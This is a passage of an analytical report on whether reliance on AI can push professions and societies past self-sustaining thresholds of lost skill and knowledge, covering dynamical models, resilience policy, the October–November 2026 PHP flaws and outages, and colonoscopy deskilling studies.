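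Multiplying η and ρ by 5 makes recovery five times faster, but it also makes the collapse under full assistance five times faster, which shortens the window for intervening from 5.1 time units to about 1. If officials need a fixed amount of time to recognise the problem and act, greater engineering resilience can leave them with too little time.

The length of a time unit in years is unknown. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that implies half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills. If adaptive capacity had a half-life of three months, one unit would be a little over four months and the 5.1 units would last nearly two years. The half-life could be much longer for a whole profession, because some knowledge disappears only when the people who have it retire.

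### What happens after the window has closed

Battu illustrates hysteresis with a simulation in which AI assistance rises steadily from 0 to 1, holds there, and then falls back to 0. If the cycle is slow enough, capacity collapses as assistance rises and does not recover as it falls. This is a stronger form of hysteresis than in the shallow lakes, which clear again once nutrients fall far enough. In Battu's model, even removing AI assistance entirely does not restore the lost capacity, because zero capacity is a stable state when a = 0.

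The remaining option is to rebuild capacity directly, for instance by retraining people, until it is above the basin boundary. If the group has given up AI completely, that boundary is only 0.046, but capacity grows very slowly just above it. Climbing from 0.06 back to 0.9 takes about 12 time units, more than twice as long as the fall to 0.046 under full assistance. Raising η would also work, because it lowers the boundary.

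Battu's model assumes a closed group, so once nobody has any capacity left, nobody can learn and the group cannot leave the low state without retraining. This can change if people trained elsewhere join and add a small, constant amount of capacity. Without AI, an inflow of about 0.002 per time unit is enough to remove the low state, so capacity eventually recovers without retraining. At a = 0.5, the inflow has to be about fifteen times larger. A single hospital that can hire from elsewhere is therefore likely to recover more easily than the model implies, but a profession that adopts AI everywhere at once has nowhere else to recruit from.

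Battu's earlier model shows how much the form of the equation matters. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (June 2026) models people's thinking as becoming more rigid while AI supplies them with answers. Rigidity otherwise decays at a constant rate. Battu describes the slow recovery in this model as hysteresis too, but in the basic version rigidity always fades after the AI is gone, whatever level it has reached. Long reliance on AI makes recovery take longer, and there is no basin boundary beyond which rigidity would last.

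### What the result depends on

Battu writes that the numbers illustrate the mechanism and "are not calibrated estimates", so the critical level of 0.583 doesn't indicate how much AI a real hospital or country can use. That level also depends on the chosen parameter values. Doubling η raises it to about 0.86. If each unit of assistance displaced 0.3 of exploration instead of 0.6, the high regime would persist even at full assistance, with the distance and return rate that the table gives for a = 0.5.

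Increasing returns matter more than any of these numbers. If z replaces z² in the gain term, halving a small capacity halves both the gain and the loss, so there is no level below which decline reinforces itself. Full assistance then reduces capacity to 0.25 rather than to zero, and withdrawing AI brings it back to about 0.96 from any positive level. Relying on AI would still do a group serious harm, but the group could always reverse it. Battu assumes increasing returns, and the case for a basin boundary in this model depends on that assumption.

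Other feedbacks can also create two stable states. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) obtains them with simple linear learning and forgetting, because people copy peers who do better. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, skill loss creates two stable states only if it outweighs the fall in the value of AI-assisted work as everyone's output becomes more alike.

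These two models also let people choose whether to use AI, whereas Battu's basic equation takes the level of assistance as given. In Battu's extension, a decision-maker weighs current output against future capacity. Someone who gives future capacity less weight than society does chooses more AI than is best for society. In Battu's numerical example, the best level for society is below the critical level and the private choice is higher. But the model leaves out differences between workers, competition between firms, the creation of new tasks and politics, any of which could change how much AI people adopt or who keeps the capacity.

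AI could also increase exploration. Battu distinguishes systems that answer immediately from systems that first ask users for their own diagnosis, then offer several alternatives for them to evaluate before recommending one. If full assistance from the second type raised exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, the distance to the basin boundary would grow from 0.91 to 0.97 and the return rate from 2.94 to 3.65. Both kinds of resilience would then be higher with AI than without it. Two hospitals could report the same AI use and accuracy while one approached collapse and the other moved away from it.

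Battu proposes an experiment that could count against the approach. Researchers would bring several teams to the same final level of AI assistance by different routes, for example quickly or slowly, and then give them an unfamiliar problem to solve unaided. If the teams did equally well, their history would not matter and the model would not need a stock of capacity. If they differed, and retraining closed the gap, this would support the idea that capacity runs down with use of AI. To look for a basin boundary, researchers would also have to vary how long teams relied on AI before losing access, and see whether teams stopped recovering beyond a certain length of reliance.

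## What do AI policies mean by resilience, and what would each meaning have governments do?

In Battu's model, a society can gain a faster recovery without a wider basin, or the reverse. A government that wants to make its country "resilient to AI" therefore has to know which it is funding. The main policy proposals seldom make this clear.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt to AI. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess risks, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure the results. For example, two American research agencies expected AI to become good at finding software flaws, so they invested early in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks. This capacity to adapt is closest to what Walker and colleagues call adaptability. The definition does not specify how large a shock society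 should be able to take, how fast it should recover or what it should preserve. A country could therefore run the cycle well whether it spent everything on backups or everything on keeping doctors in practice. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that some damage could be permanent. They warn that upheaval in the labour market could make society unstable, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

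A broader definition, familiar from disaster planning, lists four abilities: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. A hospital resists an AI-assisted cyberattack by asking staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. It absorbs the attack by cutting off infected machines while the others keep working, recovers by restoring its records from offline backups, and adapts by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it. Absorbing corresponds to ecological resilience and recovering to engineering resilience. Resisting corresponds to neither, because it makes shocks rarer or smaller without changing how the system responds to them. The definition is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't help a government choose between two abilities when it can't fully fund both.

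*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the definition closest to Holling's. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main policy. They take their definition from Marchant and Stevens, who compared ways of governing new technologies. It describes ecological resilience, in which a system can experience "shocks while retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity" and need not stay at any equilibrium. The definition leaves open the value judgment that Thorén and Olsson identified, because it does not specify which functions and values are essential or who decides.

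Later definitions are looser. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan shorten their definition to the capacity "to withstand and adapt to harm", without mentioning structure or feedbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues want technologies that help society "withstand and recover from" disruption by AI. A ministry could claim to meet either definition just by buying backups.

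### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by where they interrupt the chain of events that leads to harm. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes an email to deceive a particular person. Suppose criminals use a language model to send such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to break into its computers and sell its designs to a foreign state. Adaptation takes as given that the model exists and that the criminals have it.

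Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details away from criminals, and governments can make punishment more likely. Defence is meant to make the emails fail once they arrive. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm once the thieves have got in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which designs work. Governments can also give engineers less reason to work for the buyer, because building a weapon often takes know-how that nobody has written down. For ordinary fraud, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's introduction to the subject, suggests insurance or compensation for victims.

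These measures can serve either kind of resilience. Requiring a colleague's approval helps a company absorb the attack by stopping one deceived employee from exposing the whole business, while compensation helps victims return to normal. The framework fits best when harm begins with a distinct event, as it does here, rather than building up gradually, as when a profession slowly loses its skills.

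Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to a gradual process in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. As the AI's work becomes harder for people to check, institutions come to rely on AI auditors too, creating a reinforcing feedback loop. One proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from critical decision-making roles. That would work only if people were still able to take over, so it depends on what governments and employers did years earlier to preserve that ability.

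### What governments would pay for

A government that wanted fast return would pay for backups, incident-response teams and repair crews, and judge them by how soon service resumed. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that cities practise restarting the power grid after an attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, recommends that firms include AI failures in the continuity plans they already make for storms and power cuts. Restoring one system quickly may achieve little if it depends on others that are still down. New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

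A government that wanted society to absorb larger shocks would pay for spare capacity, several suppliers, systems that can work separately, and people who can do the job without AI. Jackson's argument for such measures starts from the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures combine in ways nobody foresees and leave little time to correct them. Jackson expects AI agents, which are systems that act on their own, to make such accidents a normal part of life.

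He therefore recommends firebreaks, which stop a failure from spreading. A firm can cap the number of orders an agent may place per hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order into thousands. It can also prepare to cut itself off from outside systems until others have dealt with a fault. A person who lets an agent manage their money can keep a second account, which the agent can't reach, to pay the bills if something goes wrong.

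The two goals conflict most clearly over standardisation. Suppose a region's 100 hospitals can either share one diagnostic AI or split equally among four. Each system has a 10% chance of failing once in a year. The shared system's supplier fixes it in one day, because every customer is waiting on the same repair, while each of the four smaller suppliers takes three days. If no more than 30 hospitals are down at once, the others can take their difficult cases.

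| | One shared system | Four separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 10% | 34% |
| Time to repair a failure | 1 day | 3 days |
| Average hospital-days lost per year | 10 | 30 |
| How often more than 30 hospitals are down at once | 1 year in 10 | about 1 year in 1,000 |

In this invented example, the shared system fails less often, recovers sooner and loses a third as many hospital-days. But about once a decade it leaves the region with no hospital to send difficult cases to. A minister who judged the systems by average downtime would choose the shared one, even though it is worse at absorbing a shock.

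The four systems have this advantage only if they fail independently. If all four products run on the same AI model, a fault in that model can stop all 100 hospitals, and repairs may still take three days. Such connections can be hard to see. The Marconi Society's *The Future of Resilience in the Age of AI* attributes most failures of resilience to hidden dependencies among systems such as cloud computing, energy and logistics, and few to a single technical fault.

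Narayanan and Kapoor have the same worry about whole economies. If most applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is one of their reasons for opposing nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few developers. They prefer competition, openly released models and several regulators. They concede that measures that could help society absorb such attacks could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

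Efficiency causes a similar conflict. Jackson compares AI risk to supply-chain risk, where firms learned that holding almost no stock could hurt their profits once disruptions became common. Doctors who can diagnose without AI are like spare stock, because the hospital pays for their weekly practice but needs the skill only occasionally. Fast recovery makes this expense harder to justify, because the doctors rarely have to work without the AI.

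### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. AI had helped to find them, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a server without logging in, and might then steal data or alter the site.

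Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected reports from 21 October, the day the fixes were released, and the day after. Some operators had taken their sites offline as a precaution. Others discussed changing a few settings to reduce the risk, but Gina Peter Banyard, a core PHP developer, replied that only updating would give real protection. Amazon found evidence of an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, recounts how operators around the world rushed to install the new versions after the release.

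Isolating the sites limited the danger, and a common repair let them return. Standardisation had made the problem much larger, since two flaws in one language, PHP, exposed a majority of the world's websites. But it also made the repair faster, because one team could write fixes for everyone. Those fixes covered only four recent versions. Tsai quotes unconfirmed claims that the flaws went back to PHP 5, a far older version. If so, sites still running old software may have had no quick way to repair it.

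Attackers did exploit the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes no mass attacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle this, because the danger may have been small or fast patching may have removed it in time. Researchers would learn more by counting successful attacks on sites that stayed unpatched.

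### The outages of November 2026

On 11 November, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Microsoft traced the failure in part to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines also had an outage. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

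The US government and the affected companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its failure. The clearest connection with AI is indirect and concerns the NSA, which said its internal network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said staff had been patching systems after the PHP alert and some of those systems did not come back up. If he is right, AI helped find a flaw that people then hurried to repair, and the repair caused the outage.

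The companies have said little about how they restored service. The aviation authority contained the harm by grounding aircraft while its network was faulty, which protected passengers but stopped the service. In an unrelated incident, keeping systems separate probably limited the damage. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that intruders broke into a CIA system that handles publicly available information but obtained nothing classified.

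The outages were temporary and mainly tested engineering resilience. They provide little evidence of how wide any basin is, because nobody knows how much longer each outage could have lasted before the disruption became self-reinforcing.

The outages show that repair work can itself cause shocks. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists the causes as a months-old fix, a router installation, a software bug and a disaster-recovery test in which an organisation interrupted its service while practising how to restore it.

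When Goldstein ran Chicago's information technology, he let new patches "bake in", waiting for others to find out whether they broke anything. He thinks waiting is now too risky for organisations. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report that attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Publishing a fix therefore also helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Organisations also have more fixes to install. Microsoft repaired nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone.

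When some organisations waited to install patches, a bad patch could not hit all of them at once. If everyone installs patches immediately, they close security holes sooner but lose this protection. Jackson gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update in 2024 disrupted customers around the world. But a delay of two or three weeks would probably not have protected customers from Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden for months.

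A government might therefore require immediate patching for systems exposed to the internet, which attackers can reach easily, and staggered updates for isolated ones. For the most important services, it could also require a second system that doesn't receive the same update on the same day.

### How much has anyone tested?

Organisations have long experience responding to cyberattacks, but hardly anyone has tested resilience measures against harm from AI in particular. Methods for detecting AI-generated content, for example, are still immature. Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the merits of the measures they list.

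Supporters rely mostly on precedents. In his introduction, Bernardi points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided people for years. Attackers could download these tools freely, but the tools became a core part of defence because defenders knew their own systems better and funded much of the development. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading online shops and search engines.

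In both precedents, people learned from many separate failures. One car crash leaves the rest of the road network working, and engineers have thousands of crashes to study. When a whole profession loses a skill, society gets far fewer chances to learn, and some catastrophes might allow no second attempt. The precedents are therefore better evidence that societies can adapt to scams and cyberattacks than that they can adapt to dependence on AI.

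Hospitals could test themselves more directly by working for a planned day without the diagnostic AI, ready to switch it back on if patients were at risk. This would mostly measure engineering resilience, by showing how much more slowly staff work and how long the queue takes to clear. Simulations of longer outages could then estimate when the queue would start to grow out of control, which would give a rough idea of the basin's edge.

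Public money for such work has been modest. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered a total of £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 each, for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion across causes that include technical work on resilience.

### Who carries the burden?

Critics often object that resilience policy shifts the burden from developers to the public. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, and accept that people find restricting those companies morally satisfying because the companies create the risks. The public in effect subsidises a risky product if its developer profits while schools and hospitals pay to protect themselves.

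Individuals may also end up with much of the work. Jackson would have them check important AI answers with people they trust, limit what their AI agents can access and report misbehaviour. These precautions are sensible, but not everyone has the time or knowledge to take them. Most of the experts in Imagining the Digital Future's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) thought that individual "grit" and adapting after the fact would not be enough.

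Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions punish the wrong people, namely companies whose tools others misuse and everyone who would have used those tools well. They also think restrictions can't work for long. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a single advance that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, by contrast, helps against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI.

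This is a good argument that society needs its own defences, but it doesn't follow that taxpayers should fund them. A government could charge developers a levy to pay for hospitals' spare capacity without restricting any model. Narayanan and Kapoor see problems with legal liability, partly because it is often unclear what caused a harm, but a levy would not require proof of what caused each harm. Their reply also works best when an attacker is to blame. If a hospital becomes dependent on a product that works as its supplier promised, nobody has misused anything, and the supplier gains from the dependence.

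Firms have some reason to pay for resilience. Jackson argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later could overtake the leader if it suffers slightly less from accidents. Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and costs of 98, and a rival starts ten years later with the same benefits and 5% lower costs. The leader is 20 ahead by then, and the rival catches up in about four years. But if the leader's costs were only 20 a year, a rival with 5% lower costs would need 800 years to catch up. Resilience therefore gives a large competitive advantage only where accidents cancel most of the benefits, and a firm that expects few accidents will be tempted to spend less on it.

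A firm that gives an unreliable agent access to a shared network also exposes its customers and suppliers to part of the risk, and a firm that protects itself may still suffer from another firm's failure. Jackson proposes that businesses cooperate or governments lead. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government is good at building resilience, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

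Even a capable government or company may prefer to pay for fast recovery, because its success is easier to see. A minister can point to an outage that ended within an hour, but not to a crisis that spare capacity prevented. Goldstein notices the same bias in companies, which have graded their technology leaders on how much AI they adopt. He wants boards to give at least equal weight to whether the company keeps operating, and to fund stability even though no dashboard will show a return on it.

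## Is there evidence that AI can push a society past a threshold?

Using AI has changed how well some people work without it, but nobody has yet shown a change that sustains itself after the AI is gone. How much a government should spend on keeping people in practice depends on whether lost skill returns once people need it again. If it does, weekly practice is modest insurance against outages, but if it doesn't, practice may be a society's only protection against losing the skill permanently.

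Warnings about a threshold can contain three different claims: that AI causes a change, that the change is abrupt, and that it sustains itself once its cause has gone. Only a self-sustaining change is a regime shift, and suddenness is a poor guide to whether one has happened. A hospital's unaided detection rate could drop within a month of the hospital buying an AI system and recover a month after the system was switched off, or it could fall by half a percentage point a year and never recover. To tell these cases apart, someone has to remove the AI and see whether the rate recovers, which would take a whole career by the strict standard that Schröder and colleagues set for experiments.

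### How shared knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could cause a self-sustaining loss of knowledge even though it improves everyone's decisions at first. Its model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms and history. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing alone, because a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

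The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who studies an unusual case learns about the patient and also a little about the disease, which helps other doctors later. But the doctor does all the work and gains only from what they learn about the patient. Economists call the benefit to others an externality. Because of it, people put less effort into learning than would be best for society, even before AI arrives.

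AI enters the model as accurate advice about the individual case. Doctors respond by working less hard on each case themselves, so they also produce less general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision with which a community knows facts that keep changing, for example as new diseases and treatments appear. From one period to the next it follows

X_next = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λE))

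where E is everyone's combined effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the facts change. Effort also depends on X, since studying a patient pays off more when doctors understand diseases. Less knowledge therefore leads to less effort, which leads to less knowledge.

This feedback can cause a collapse only if people cut their effort sharply when its reward falls, with an elasticity above 4. Suppose the stock of knowledge is already small and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, while the reward for effort falls to about 71%. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to half, which is more than enough to stop the decline, but with an elasticity of 6 they cut it to an eighth, and the decline continues.

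Below an elasticity of 4, accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the knowledge returns if people give up the AI. Above 4, the community can have two stable states, one with a lot of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI lowers the amount of knowledge in the high state and raises the threshold below which a community ends up with none. At a critical accuracy, the threshold meets the high state, and beyond that accuracy every community ends up with no general knowledge.

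An elasticity above 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward would then reduce effort by more than a third. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate the elasticity for any profession. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of the model often omit this condition, and that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties could keep people learning. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that medicine's minimum years of training make effort less elastic.

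For communities at risk of collapse, the paper proposes limiting the accuracy of AI in two phases. A regulator would first block AI recommendations completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It would then allow AI again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that maximizes long-run welfare, for instance by adding random errors to the recommendations.

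This policy works only if knowledge is still above the basin boundary that applies without AI. Below that boundary, even a complete ban would not prevent collapse. Welfare lost during the ban also doesn't affect the calculation, however long the ban lasts, because the calculation averages welfare over an unlimited future. The cap may leave little room for error. When a community shares knowledge very widely, the best accuracy approaches ε/(ε + 1) of the critical accuracy, where ε is the elasticity. That fraction is more than 80% whenever collapse is possible, so a regulator who overestimated the critical accuracy by 25% would set the cap high enough to cause collapse.

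### Would older experts prevent the collapse?

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it is alike and learns only to solve their own problems. Real communities also include older specialists who teach others and check what the community knows. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help in providing for the young is one explanation evolutionary anthropologists give for why humans live so long after childbearing age. AI does not remove these specialists' reason for doing this work, because they weren't doing it for the private benefit that AI replaces. They would therefore keep adding some general knowledge even if novices stopped learning.

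Acemoglu and colleagues had already analysed a similar inflow, from data that AI systems generate in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. They proved that any constant inflow replaces the state of zero knowledge with one of low but positive knowledge. But they did not work out when a community would still get stuck in that low state.

For example, suppose the elasticity is 10, Σ² is 0.1, and people's effort adds 4G(X)¹⁰ to general knowledge each period, where G(X) is the chance that they get the general part of a problem right. Without AI, the high state is at about 3.8 and the basin boundary is at 1.2. An AI accurate enough to halve effort at every level of knowledge removes the high state. Knowledge then falls, and once it is below 1.2, giving up the AI no longer returns it to the high state.

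If specialists contribute a constant 0.048 per period, 2% of what ordinary effort adds in the high state, the same AI reduces knowledge to 0.78, a fifth of its previous level. If the community then gives up the AI, knowledge recovers, but takes nearly 40 periods to regain 90% of its previous level. The specialists therefore turn a permanent collapse into a severe but reversible decline. If they contributed less than about 1.3% instead of 2%, the community would stay near the bottom even after giving up the AI.

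Robbins is therefore right that a small group of such people could remove the trap, but it is unclear where their successors would come from. Today's specialists learned partly by doing work that AI now does, so the group's contribution might hold up for thirty years and then shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts the passing of unwritten knowledge from experts to novices. Robbins would create posts for senior practitioners to audit and correct AI output. This would keep the present experts at work, but somebody would still have to train the next generation.

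### A model of capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to tie a threshold to data. Their model tracks a population's capability, H, and the share of tasks it delegates to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. The constant ε, here 0.01, lets them relearn even when they have almost no capability left. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others delegate. Delegating erodes people's own capability, which makes delegating more attractive.

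For any K below 1, a population can settle into full capability without delegation or into no capability with full delegation. The first outcome disappears only at K = 1. The threshold of about 0.85 that Park and colleagues emphasise is where average final capability fell most steeply in a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps. That average was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but only 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90.

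The regime disappears at K = 1, but near K = 0.85 its basin is narrow enough for random fluctuations to carry people out of it. Everyone in the simulation started with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. A different starting point, more noise or a longer run could move the 0.85 threshold.

Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on tests of professional knowledge by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If 0.85 were a real threshold for professions, AI would by this measure have reached it more than three years ago. Park and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds, because tests may overstate competence in real work.

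They also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. With three shared parameters, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the scores. But the data cover the spread of the internet, and nearly all of them predate widely used AI chatbots. They also left the second equation out of the fit, and with it the feedback that creates two regimes. When delegation is set from outside the model and stays below 1, the first equation has only one steady level of capability, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a threshold.

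Other causes could explain much of the decline in scores. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 to 472, and 17 points of that drop came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic disrupted schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause.

In their simulation with K = 0.9, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but that is relative to 0.159, and the population still ends up with well under half of the capability it started with. Making people do 40% of their tasks without AI raised final capability to 0.53.

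Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible doesn't follow from their equation. They estimate that, with all AI removed, a population starting from zero would need about 2,000 time units to reach half of full capability. Solving the equation with their values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability returns. Elsewhere in the paper they put recovery at 78 units. Under full delegation, with their forgetting rate of 0.03, capability also takes about 92 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. People who gave up AI completely would therefore regain their skill roughly as fast as they had lost it. Capability stays low because people keep delegating, and it recovers if the AI is removed. Battu's model makes the stronger assumption that nobody can relearn from zero, so lost capacity never returns without help.

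Park and colleagues concede that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". Even the decay rates need caution, because they took each of the four from a single result, which the model was then bound to match. For navigation, they turned a correlation of −0.68 between satnav use and spatial memory into a 30% loss of skill, although a correlation does not measure the size of a loss. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test of situational awareness as a 38% fall in the average pilot's capability, but a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost far less than that.

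### What happened when people worked without AI

The education rate comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, in which nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without ChatGPT, but then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems than students without ChatGPT and did as well on the test.

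This is strong evidence that unrestricted AI can cause a change. But Park and colleagues treat the 17% as forgetting, when the students were only just learning the tested material and so had learned less rather than lost a skill. Park and colleagues also cite the hint group as a full recovery, although that group never fell behind on the test. A single test after practice can't show whether the students who used ordinary ChatGPT later caught up.

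*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by comparing the decisions people make after the AI is taken away with those they would have made if they had never had it. One such comparison can reveal a loss, but to show that the loss sustains itself, researchers would have to repeat the comparison long after people had gone back to working without the AI.

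Even a single comparison is hard to do well. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles from the start.

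Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who were still using AI for colonoscopies. The clinics switched the AI on for some days and off for others, and the researchers counted what doctors found on the days without it. Park and colleagues rely on this study for endoscopy, and describe the fall in adenoma detection as what happened when the AI was removed. But the doctors never stopped using AI for long, so the study did not measure recovery.

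*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the Polish study. Critics point out that the mix of patients changed, that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that two other measures did not fall significantly. The last objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the number varies so much between patients that chance could explain the drop. The number of advanced growths did not fall at all, but they are so rare that even a fall of nearly half would have been within the margin of error.

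*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recovery. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

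| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before they used it. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. That range excludes a lasting loss as large as the 31% fall in odds in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

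Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this because it did not test unaided performance during the AI phase, so the Norwegian doctors may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Each doctor had done at most a few hundred procedures with AI, in clinics full of colleagues who had trained without it. The trial is good evidence that individuals can stop using AI after a short period without lasting harm, but it has little bearing on a profession that has relied on AI for a generation.

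Training with AI may even improve skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study had only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result.

A community's shared knowledge is harder to study than individual skill. Acemoglu and colleagues report that activity and engagement on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, have fallen since people began asking AI instead. They cite earlier research that attributes the fall to AI, and describe a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. The Stack Overflow case closely resembles their model, since a public answer there benefits many later readers who did nothing to produce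 it.

The fall shows that people share less in public, not that programmers know less. The decline could sustain itself, because a site with fewer experts attracts fewer questions, which gives the remaining experts less reason to stay. Nobody has been able to measure recovery, because programmers still have the AI.

### Abrupt change among machines

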